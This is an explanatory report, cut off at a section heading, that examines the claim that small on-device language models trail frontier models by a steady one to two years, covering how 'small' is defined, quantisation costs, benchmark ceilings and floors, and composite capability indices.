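# How far small language models lag behind frontier models, and whether the lag is constant

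## The claim of a one-to-two-year lag

Small language models are compact enough to run on a phone or a laptop. They have a few billion parameters, the stored numbers that determine a model's output, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. By 2026 models of this size could follow instructions, operate other software and answer questions on a phone, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Developers keep releasing small models that match scores only the largest models could reach a year or more earlier. Many people have concluded from this that small models lag the best models by one to two years, and that the lag holds steady.

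The rule comes from cases such as the often-repeated comparison of PaLM with Phi-3-mini. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. Two years later, Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion. Both score above 60% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects introduced by *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), compared the two and reported that the smallest model scoring above 60% had shrunk 142-fold in two years.

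Stanford HAI's figure of a 142-fold reduction in model size is too high. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, scored 67.6% on MMLU in March 2022, the month before PaLM. PaLM was therefore not the smallest model above 60% that year, and the reduction from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini is about 18-fold. Starting from Chinchilla lengthens the interval only from 24 months to 25. Phi-3-mini also scored higher than Chinchilla, at 68.8% according to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), although each company ran the test in its own way and Stanford HAI takes company-reported scores as accurate.

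Two details limit what the case can show. First, 60% is a middling score on MMLU, where random guessing earns 25% and human experts average 89.8%. Second, the lag depends on whether the threshold is "above 60%" or "60% or more". The Chinchilla paper lists Gopher, an older DeepMind model from 2021, at exactly 60.0%. If the threshold is "60% or more", the lag starts with Gopher and exceeds 27 months.

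### The terms

A model stores billions of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training. Parameters take up memory, so their number largely determines where a model can run. After Microsoft quantised Phi-3-mini, cutting each parameter to 4 bits, the model took up about 1.8 gigabytes and ran on an iPhone 14 with no network connection. PaLM would need about 270 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter.

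Developers measure training text in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, close to the ratio its paper recommends for making the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion, about 870 per parameter. That is an inefficient use of compute by Chinchilla's standard, but a developer who needs a model to fit on a phone can train it on more text without making it larger. Microsoft gives more credit to the quality of the text than to the amount.

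A benchmark, such as MMLU, is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare two models on the same scale.

An open-weight model, such as Phi-3-mini, is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Stanford HAI points out that developers of such models often still withhold the code or training data. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and users send requests to the developer's service.

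The frontier model is the model with the highest score on the chosen measure at a given date, whatever its size. It changes, often within months, and can differ from one benchmark to another.

A reasoning model is one that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This can improve scores greatly. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored 74.4% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, against 9.3% for the company's GPT-4o, which answers directly. Stanford HAI reported that o1 was also nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower. Slowness is a serious problem on a phone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, noted in August 2025 that some reasoning models average 20,000 tokens per answer. At the 12 tokens per second that Microsoft measured for Phi-3-mini on the iPhone 14, such an answer takes about 28 minutes. Newer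 phones are faster, but a small reasoning model that matches an old frontier model's score may still be much less convenient to use than that model was.

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Phi-3-mini's training text came partly from the web and partly from larger models, and *Phi-3 Technical Report* attributes the model's strength for its size to this mixture and to heavy filtering. Distillation is one reason to expect a lag, because nobody can train on a larger model's outputs until the larger model exists.

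### Three claims in one

The popular rule becomes easier to test once it is in symbols. Pick a benchmark and a score s on it. Let F(s) be the date on which a frontier model first reached s, and S(s) the date on which a small model first did. The lag is the difference in months:

L(s) = S(s) − F(s)

"Small models are a steady one to two years behind" then contains three separate claims:

1. The lag exists. Small models do reach the scores that frontier models set, only later, so L(s) is above zero and finite.
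2. It is about one to two years long, so L(s) lies between 12 and 24 months.
3. It is constant, so L(s) stays the same as s rises and the years pass.

The frontier model is by definition the best model of any size, so a small model can never reach a score before the frontier does, and the lag L(s) cannot be negative. But the lag may not be finite for every score. Small models may take a very long time to reach some scores, or never reach them, and a list of successful catch-ups leaves those scores out. Phi-3-mini's results include a possible example. Microsoft ran it and GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, through the same tests. Phi-3-mini came close on MMLU, with 68.8% to GPT-3.5's 71.4%, but on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 64.0% to GPT-3.5's 85.8%. Someone who collects only matches will record the MMLU result, or one close to it, and omit the TriviaQA result.

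The PaLM case provides only one data point on the length of the lag. At one score on one test, the lag was 24 or 25 months, which is at or just above the top of the one-to-two-year range.

A single match can't show whether the lag is constant, because that requires comparing at least two lags. Even a run of matches that all fall between 12 and 24 months would not settle the question. Suppose frontier models reach 50% on some test in January 2022, 60% in January 2023 and 70% in January 2024, and small models reach the same scores in January 2023, July 2024 and January 2026. The lags are 12, 18 and 24 months, which all fit "one to two years" even though the lag has doubled. The lag could also be constant and the one-to-two-year figure wrong, as would happen if small models always trailed by six months.

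The lag of open-weight models of any size behind closed models has already shrunk. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks each open-weight model that beat all earlier ones and measures how long before it a closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in 2026, a drop of about two thirds in a year and a half. Most of these models are very large, so the figures do not apply to models small enough to run on phones, but they show that a lag can persist without staying constant.

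Popular accounts tend not to distinguish between these claims. Scientific American's *Where AI Is Now* (2025) reported the Stanford finding and also generalized it, saying that a modern model can match one from two years earlier that was 100 times larger. Stanford HAI's evidence was one threshold on one test. In *Pocket Power*, the investor Tunguz (2026) extends the trend forward, concluding that people will run today's frontier models on their phones before they replace those phones. His conclusion depends on the rate of catch-up staying the same, but he bases it on a single example of a smaller model catching up.

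### Why the published figures disagree

Estimates of the lag range from a few months to almost two years. Most of the spread comes from differences in what people measured.

| Lag | Which models, on what measure | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 22 months | Open-weight models of any size | Before August 2025 | Epoch AI |
| 6 to 12 months | Open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card, on four measures | August 2025 | Epoch AI |
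| 23 months | One model for phones, mainly on the coding test HumanEval | April 2026 | Tunguz |
| 4 months | Open-weight models of any size, on an index of many benchmarks | May 2026 | Epoch AI |

The size limit is the most important difference. Epoch estimates that a top gaming card can hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters, ten times the size of Phi-3-mini. Every open-weight model that fits on a phone also fits on such a card, so on the same test and at the same score, the phone lag must be at least as long as the card lag. Likewise, the card lag must be at least as long as the lag for open-weight models of any size. The 6 to 12 months is therefore best read as a rough minimum for phones, at least on the measures Epoch used. People who quote it as the lag of small models in general are probably too optimistic about how soon a phone will catch up.

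The older estimate of the any-size lag is 22 months, longer than the card's 12, although by that logic the any-size lag should be the shortest in the table. The two estimates don't conflict because they come from different dates and different sets of tests. The dates matter a good deal. In 2024, Time reported Epoch AI's view that the best open models were about a year behind and that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

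The choice of test can change the figure just as much. The same list includes an October 2026 finding that, on cybersecurity skills alone, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the lag in scores. If so, every figure in the table understates the lag in real use.

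### Why forecasters want the number

A company that runs a closed model in its own data centre can refuse a request, suspend a user or withdraw the model, but it loses those powers over any model whose parameters people have already downloaded. An estimate of the lag would tell a forecaster roughly how soon an ability that exists today only in a data centre will run on hardware that people own, where no provider can see or refuse the requests. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes from the graphics-card figure that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, which leaves regulators with fewer workable options. It also notes that a company can hardly keep a market lead by staying at one level of ability.

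Some of the abilities that small models may gain after this lag are dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. If the lag for small models were reliable, we could predict when a model running on a laptop or phone would be able to do the same.

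If a frontier model first does something in December 2026, a lag of 12 to 24 months predicts that a small model will first do it between December 2027 and December 2028. This prediction assumes that the lag is constant. If lags were growing as in the invented example above, from 12 to 18 to 24 months, the next would be 30 months, and the predicted date would be June 2029.

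## Deciding which models count as small

The lag at a given score depends on when a small model first reached that score, so it also depends on which models count as small. People measure size by the parameters a model stores, the parameters it uses for each token, an "effective" count that leaves some parameters out, the memory the model needs after compression, or the computation it uses to answer. At some scores, whether small models have caught up depends on which measure is used.

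### Total and effective parameters

Total parameter count is an easy measure of size to apply to models from both 2022 and 2026. Developers of open-weight models publish it, anyone who downloads a model can check it, and it doesn't depend on the hardware running the model.

Model names are a poor guide to size. Nanbeige4.3-3B has 4.17 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige4.3-3B is the highest scoring open weights model under 20B total parameters* (2026). The "3B" leaves out the embeddings, about 28% of the parameters, which hold a row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. Embeddings take up memory but add little calculation, because the model only looks up one row for each token it reads.

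The name of Google's Gemma 4 E4B also includes a partial parameter count. The E stands for "effective", and the count leaves out embedding tables that a device can keep outside its fastest memory. This helps engineers work out what has to fit in that memory, but it is less useful for comparing models from different companies, since each company decides what to leave out.

### Active parameters

A dense model uses essentially all of its parameters to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B, for example, stores about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them, called its active parameters, per token.

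Active parameters are a good guide to speed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) timed models on an iPhone 17 Pro with a standard prompt and a fixed answer length. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which activates around 1 billion of its roughly 8 billion parameters, took 5.7 seconds. Two models with 9 billion parameters took more than 25 seconds.

The device has to hold all of a model's experts in memory, because the next token may need any of them. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen4 35B A3B needs about 17.5 gigabytes and Nanbeige4.3-3B needs about 2.1, so only Nanbeige4.3-3B will fit on a phone.

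On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Qwen4 35B A3B scores 25 and Nanbeige4.3-3B scores 15. If "small" means about 3 billion active parameters, small models have already reached 25, so the lag at that score has stopped growing. If it means less than 4.5 billion total parameters, small models have not yet reached 16, and the lag at every score from 16 to 25 is still growing. Counting active parameters therefore gives a much shorter lag, but few phones could load Qwen4 35B A3B, which has 35 billion parameters in total.

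Counting only active parameters also makes mixture-of-experts models look smaller than their performance suggests. In April 2026, on an older version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave a score of 42 to both a dense Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts one with 122 billion total and 10 billion active, so the second matched a dense model almost three times its active size. The benefit varies, though, and MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, which stores 15 billion parameters, scores 11, four points below Nanbeige4.3-3B.

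### Memory after quantisation

The memory that a model's parameters take up follows from a short formula:

gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 54 gigabytes. In July 2026 the company PrismML released Bonsai 27B, a heavily quantised version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. In the 1-bit variant every parameter is −1 or +1, and each group of 128 parameters shares a 16-bit scaling factor. The factor adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits per parameter, for a total of 1.125. At that size the model takes 3.8 gigabytes, close to the 3.9 in PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026). The ternary variant also allows zero, which raises the total to 1.71 bits per parameter.

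| Version of Qwen3.6 27B | Gigabytes | Bits per parameter | Average on PrismML's 15 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 54 | 16 | 85.0 |
| Conventional low-bit | 9.4 | about 2.8 | 72.7 |
| Ternary Bonsai | 5.9 | 1.71 | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 3.9 | 1.125 | 76.1 |

The score for the conventional version comes from The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*.

Labels such as "4-bit" can understate how many bits a file uses per parameter. PrismML puts a good 4-bit version of this model at 18 gigabytes, which works out to 5.3 bits per parameter. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, found that "2-bit" files of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 held between 2.8 and 3.6 bits per parameter, because their makers keep sensitive parts at higher precision. Anyone setting a memory limit should therefore use the actual file size.

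Running a model on a phone takes more memory than the model file alone. PrismML estimates that on an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory, an app can use about 6. That has to fit both the model and its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in the input and output. The cache can be larger than the model. For example, Qwen3-0.6B takes 1.2 gigabytes, but Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Kinetics* that its cache needs another 3.5 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens.

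The 1-bit Bonsai has 27 billion parameters but fits within 6 gigabytes, with some room left for the cache. A 6-gigabyte limit therefore includes it, while a limit of 4.5 billion parameters excludes it. It is slow, generating about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, and The Decoder reports that it uses 1% of the battery for roughly every 672 tokens. At that rate, a 20,000-token answer would use about 30% of the battery.

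### What the compression costs

By PrismML's own figures, the 1-bit model keeps 90% of the original's average score. The score drops least in maths, from 95.3 to 91.7, and most in tool use, from 80.0 to 66.0.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) independently compared the 1-bit and uncompressed versions on four coding benchmarks, with one attempt per task. The 1-bit version's loss ranged from 2.2 points on LiveCodeBench (16.8% to 14.6%) to 8.3 points on MBPP+ (77.2% to 68.9%). PrismML reports a similar loss of 6.8 points for coding.

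However, the two tests must have used very different settings. In PrismML's tests, the uncompressed model averaged 88.7 on three coding benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, so it must have scored at least 66 on LiveCodeBench even if it scored 100 on the other two. It scored 16.8% in the independent test. PrismML had the model reason at length before answering, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, the independent result is weak evidence of whether the 1-bit model can still sustain long reasoning.

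There is reason to worry about that, because smaller Bonsai models do badly at competition maths. Sukthanker and Cameron, of Microsoft, tested the 1-bit versions of two Qwen3 models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Compression lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 96.9% to 71.8%, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 91.2% to 28.7%. Both lost only about 9 points on average across seven standard language tests, so a developer who checks a compressed model only on such tests could miss most of the damage.

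The rival compression method that Sukthanker and Cameron promote also performed poorly at this size. Their best version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% with a 0.52-gigabyte file. Qwen3-0.6B at 8 bits, a smaller model with milder compression, scored 76.0% with a 0.64-gigabyte file. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (2025) likewise recommends 8 or 16 bits for mathematical reasoning in models below about 8 billion parameters.

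With simple rounding methods, accuracy can collapse when precision drops by a single bit. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) rounded the parameters of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to the nearest available value and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The model scored 67.0% at 8 bits, 61.8% at 4 bits and 26.6% at 3 bits, which is about the score expected from guessing on questions with four options.

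Compressed models also have trouble finishing their reasoning. The uncompressed 1.7-billion-parameter model finished on 99% of the MATH-500 attempts, while several 2-bit versions that Sukthanker and Cameron made finished on between 55% and 88%. Allowing longer answers may not help. When *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) raised the answer limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, a 16-bit model became more accurate but its 2-bit version did not.

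### Computing per answer

A reasoning model can make up for a lack of parameters by generating more tokens. Not counting the work on the KV cache, an answer takes about 2 × active parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Nanbeige4.3-3B generated 121,000 tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, which comes to at least 7 × 10¹⁴ operations even with its embeddings excluded. The true figure is higher because the model's looped design sends each token through the same layers more than once. A dense model with 70 billion parameters would use 7 × 10¹⁴ operations in about 5,200 tokens.

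Few phone users would wait for that much text. The previous version, Nanbeige4.2-3B, produced 14 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. At that speed, 121,000 tokens take 2.4 hours. When Artificial Analysis limited models to 16,000 tokens of context, Nanbeige4.2-3B shared first place on its phone benchmarks with a score of 63. With a limit of one minute per answer, its score fell to 18.

A small model can also make many attempts at a problem. Liu, Gao and colleagues tested this on competition maths in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025). In one set-up, the small model wrote several possible next steps, a separate reward model graded them, and the small model continued from the best. In another, it wrote many full answers, and the researchers used grades or a vote to choose one. Most experiments allowed between 4 and 256 candidates. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B answered each problem once.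 With the best set-up, a 1-billion-parameter model beat it on MATH-500, and a 3-billion-parameter model beat it on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a harder exam.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the reward models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. With the largest, the "1B" system would be far too big for a phone. The results also depended heavily on which reward model was used. With some of them, step-by-step search did worse than a simple majority vote.

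Sadhukhan and colleagues replied that comparisons of this kind make small models look too efficient, because they count arithmetic and ignore the time a chip spends reading the KV cache. If the prompt is short, their cost formula is approximately:

C ≈ 2NPL + (r + I)NDL²

Here N is the number of attempts, P the active parameters, L the tokens per attempt and D the size of the cache per token. The constant r depends on the model's design, and I is the chip's speed at arithmetic relative to its speed at reading memory. Doubling the length of an answer doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Small models save little on the second term, since doubling the parameters of a Qwen3 model makes its cache only 1.18 times as large. On AIME 2024, extra computing helped more when used for a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters. Beyond that size, it helped more when used for longer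 answers or more attempts.

This objection is weaker for phones. The formula describes a data centre, where a chip serves many people at once and spreads the time spent reading the parameters over all of them. A personal device usually serves one person, so it spends much of its time reading parameters while its capacity for arithmetic sits idle. Galanti and colleagues point out that it can use this idle capacity to run several attempts at once in little extra time.

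In an experiment on programming tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote eight programs for each task. The system ran them on visible tests and submitted one that passed, and hidden tests then determined whether that program was correct. With this method, the small model scored higher than a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on HumanEval+ (87.5% to 85.1%) and BigCodeBench (58.2% to 56.6%), but lower on MBPP+ (74.2% to 77.9%) and LiveCodeBench (19.8% to 27.1%).

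These gains depend on having a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. With 50 attempts on BigCodeBench, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 67.9% when it had the benchmark's tests and 53.5% when it had to write its own. The gains also depend on at least one attempt being right, and even 500 attempts produced no correct program for 57% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. The large model would probably improve with eight attempts too, so the experiment is better evidence about cost than about ability.

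The amount of computing a model uses per answer is a poor definition of "small", because it changes with the settings and the task even if the model stays the same. But any claim that a small model matches a frontier model should include how many tokens and attempts the small model used. Without those numbers, a reader can't tell whether it would be useful on a phone.

### The cut-offs in use

Organisations that test small models define "small" very differently. For its phone benchmark, the industry group MLCommons (2026) simply chose three Llama models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* sets a memory limit for phones, and the firm has a separate "Tiny" class based on total parameters.

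| Cut-off | Rule | Largest model admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, "Tiny" | Under 4.5 billion total parameters | 4.5 billion |
| MLCommons, phones | Three chosen models | 8 billion |
| Artificial Analysis, phones | 8 gigabytes after quantisation, including the KV cache for 8,000 tokens | Under 16 billion at 4 bits, more at fewer bits |
| Epoch AI | Runs on one top gaming graphics card | About 40 billion |

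Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* sets the limit for the same "Tiny" class at 4 billion parameters, which would exclude Nanbeige4.3-3B, which scores 15 on the Intelligence Index. The next-best model in the class, K2 Horizon 3.7B, scores 8, so lowering the limit by half a billion parameters cuts the top score by 7 points.

The 8-gigabyte rule is generous, since PrismML estimates that an app can use about 6 gigabytes of memory on a 12-gigabyte iPhone. Artificial Analysis scored 41 model files at launch, and 33 of them ran on the iPhone 17 Pro.

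Epoch AI's limit suits a question about home computers. Epoch AI's data cover more than 40 open-weight models, but only one, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, has fewer than 4.5 billion parameters.

In the rest of this report, a small model is an open-weight model with at most about 4.5 billion total parameters, and the size of any larger model is given when it is mentioned. The limit is on parameters rather than memory mainly because a model's parameter count doesn't change when compression improves. Under a memory limit, a new quantisation method could make an old 27-billion-parameter model count as small, and the measured lag would shrink although nobody had trained a better model. The limit also suits phones, since 4.5 billion parameters take up about 2.3 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

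This definition excludes the 1-bit Bonsai 27B, so it may underestimate what a phone can do. Someone forecasting what phones can do should instead set a memory limit and test the compressed files. The lag measured that way should be no longer than the lag for small models, as long as the small models score as well when compressed to 4 bits.

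## Choosing a measure of capability

A benchmark can separate two models only if its questions are neither too easy nor too hard for them. Small models and frontier models differ so much in capability that few benchmarks suit both. A badly chosen benchmark can distort the score gap, the difference in points between the best small model and the frontier model on the same day. It can also distort the lag, though usually less.

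### Ceilings and floors

Because scores can't exceed 100%, a frontier model can lead a small model that scores 87% by at most 13 points, however capable it is. Once frontier models get close to the maximum, any progress by small models narrows the score gap, even if the difference in ability stays the same or grows.

Faulty questions also lower the highest score a model can reach. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the three lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Even a perfect model could have scored only about 57% on those tiers.

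A ceiling distorts the lag less, because the lag at 60% depends on when frontier and small models first reached 60%, not on what frontier models score now. Near the ceiling, though, one or two questions can decide which model reached a score first. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. That is about as long as the lag itself, so developers may have stopped reporting a test by the time small models catch up on it.

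Floor effects are a bigger problem for measuring the lag. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested MiniCPM5-2B, a small model with 2.6 billion parameters, on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and it scored 0%. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, it passed 1% of the tasks. The lag can't be calculated from a score of zero, because there is no date on which the small model reached any higher score. We can only report how long ago frontier models first scored above zero, which is a lower bound on the lag that grows every month. A floor also hides progress, since the next small model could be much better at physics and still score 0%.

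Test designers can widen a benchmark's useful range by mixing easy and hard questions. However, *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that spreading a fixed number of questions over many levels leaves few at each level, which makes the results noisy. Combining many benchmarks reduces this trade-off.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A composite index turns scores on many benchmarks into one number. Some indices are plain averages. Others use item response theory, a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to language models with this formula:

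score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21. A model must gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark separates similar models better but saturates sooner.

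In an invented example, an easy test has a difficulty of 120 and a hard test has a difficulty of 150, both with a slope of 0.1. The small model starts with a capability of 130 and the frontier model with 160. Both models later gain 20 points.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, capability 130 | 73.1% | 11.9% |
| Frontier model, capability 160 | 98.2% | 73.1% |
| Score gap | 25.1 | 61.2 |
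| Small model, capability 150 | 95.3% | 50.0% |
| Frontier model, capability 180 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Score gap | 4.5 | 45.3 |

The capability gap is 30 points throughout, but someone who looked only at the easy test would think the small model had almost caught up.

In practice researchers know the scores and have to work out the capabilities. With p as the score, the formula rearranges to:

C_m = D_b + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α_b

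If the small model took only the easy test, the frontier model took only the hard one, and both scored 73.1%, the second term would be 10 for each. That would put the small model at 130 and the frontier model at 160. The method can compare them even without a shared test, as long as enough other models took both tests for their scores to establish how much harder the hard test is.

Under the same formula, scores near the ceiling measure capability imprecisely. With a slope of 0.1, one more correct answer on a 100-question test adds 0.4 points to the estimated capability if it raises the score from 50% to 51%, but 7 points if it raises the score from 98% to 99%.

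Ho and colleagues estimated each model's capability together with each benchmark's difficulty and slope, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The index has no maximum, and its zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The ECI measures frontier models much better than small ones. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing, and a small model tested mainly on hard new benchmarks may not have four. An Epoch AI staff member also explains in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that coverage of smaller models is patchier because the group prioritizes frontier models. The data Epoch AI used in September 2026 contain no small model released after September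 2024.

The highest-scoring small model in those data is Phi-3-mini, at 117.0, with a 90% interval of 107.6 to 120.5. Frontier models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year, so the 13-point width of that interval equals about two years of their progress.

The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but assume for simplicity. They found, for example, that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tests an alternative with four separate skills. The simplification matters for small models because their abilities can be uneven. Phi-3-mini was much weaker on factual recall than on MMLU, so its place on a single scale depends on how many recall tests the index contains.

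Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the distances between models on the ECI come largely from the assumed S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. In Lewis's view, benchmark data can usually show that one model is better than another but not by how much.

This is a strong argument against relying on score gaps, but it hardly applies to the lag. Rescaling the scores changes the distances between models but not their order. If a small model first matches a two-year-old frontier model today, the lag is two years on every scale that ranks the models in the same order. Changing the mix of tests can change that order, so the choice of tests still affects the lag.

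Artificial Analysis launched its own item-response index, the Progress Index, in October 2026. The company says the index's scale stays consistent over time, so people can compare models released years apart. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model's result at its highest-scoring effort setting, and Epoch AI also uses the best score across settings. Both indices may therefore include answers that a small model would take hours to produce on a phone.

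### When an index changes

The better-known Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. That makes it easy to understand, but its scale changes whenever the firm replaces a test. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists five substantial revisions in 2026.

| Version | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, January | GDPval-AA (office work), AA-Omniscience (factual recall), CritPt (physics) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
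| 4.1, June | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks), τ³-Banking (customer service) | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench |
| 4.2, September | AA-Briefcase (long office projects), GDP.pdf (long documents) | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3, September | AutomationBench-AA (business software), Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| 5.0, October | FrontierCode 2.0 (programming), Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks), HLE-Diamond (expert questions), CritPt v2 hard subset | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, original CritPt |

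No test from the January version remains in the current one unchanged.

The same model, MiniCPM5-2B, scored 23 on version 4.1.1 and 15 on version 4.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because frontier models had saturated it. The firm also added two tests, which together carry 25% of the weight. Scoring zero on both would by itself cut MiniCPM5-2B's score from 23 to about 17.

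Its published results suggest that this is close to what happened. GDP.pdf adds 0.1 points. AA-Briefcase can add at most about 2 points, because the other tests already account for 13 of the 15 points. The largest contribution, 3.9 points, comes from a measure of how well a model avoids wrong answers, where MiniCPM5-2B does well by declining to answer 71% of the questions.

Version 5 had a similar effect on open-weight models of all sizes. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, widened from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure understates the gap, because Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's parameters. The best models that people could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

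The new tests explain much of the change. The firm dropped the 30 of 70 CritPt problems that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. This makes it easier to distinguish between frontier models, but it removes the questions weaker models were most likely to get right. Most of the open models scored under 10% on Terminal-Bench-Science. The firm also raised the share of the index that uses private or held-out material from 20% in version 4.1 to 60%, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to the tests.

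The 3-point and 12-point gaps describe different sets of tasks, so neither is the true gap. Measuring a lag requires scores for the old frontier models and the new small model on the same version of an index, and the old models' scores may not exist. Only the newest models had been re-scored on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, switched to the ECI in November 2026.

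### Converting points into months

If the frontier rises at a steady pace, a score gap converts into months as follows:

months behind = 12 × score gap ÷ frontier's gain in points per year

Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. (For simplicity, Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model.) A gap of 7 points is therefore 6 months at the faster pace and 14 months at the slower one. If small models had stayed 7 points behind as the pace increased, their lag in months would have fallen by more than half.

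A gap in points should be converted to a lag in time using the pace at which the frontier rose across that gap. When Phi-3-mini came out in April 2024, it was 10.6 points behind the frontier model, GPT-4 Turbo. At 6 points a year, that gap equals a lag of 21 months. At 14 points a year, the lag would be 9 months, which is impossible because GPT-4, released 13 months earlier in March 2023, scored well above Phi-3-mini's 117. The exact lag is unknown because the ECI leaves out models from before 2023.

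Even with the right pace, converting points to months is imprecise, because the frontier moves in jumps. If a small model had reached 130 in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, the 44-point gap would convert to a lag of 38 months at 14 points a year. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet first reached 130 in June 2024, so the lag would be only 29 months. Part of the error comes from the arrival of reasoning models, when the frontier rose almost 7 points in three months, and part from Fable 5.2, which scored about 6 points above the trend. Looking up when a frontier model first reached the small model's score is more accurate, and the conversion should be used only when that date is missing.

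The formula also does not predict when small models will reach today's frontier score. That depends on how quickly small models improve, which may differ from how quickly frontier models do.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

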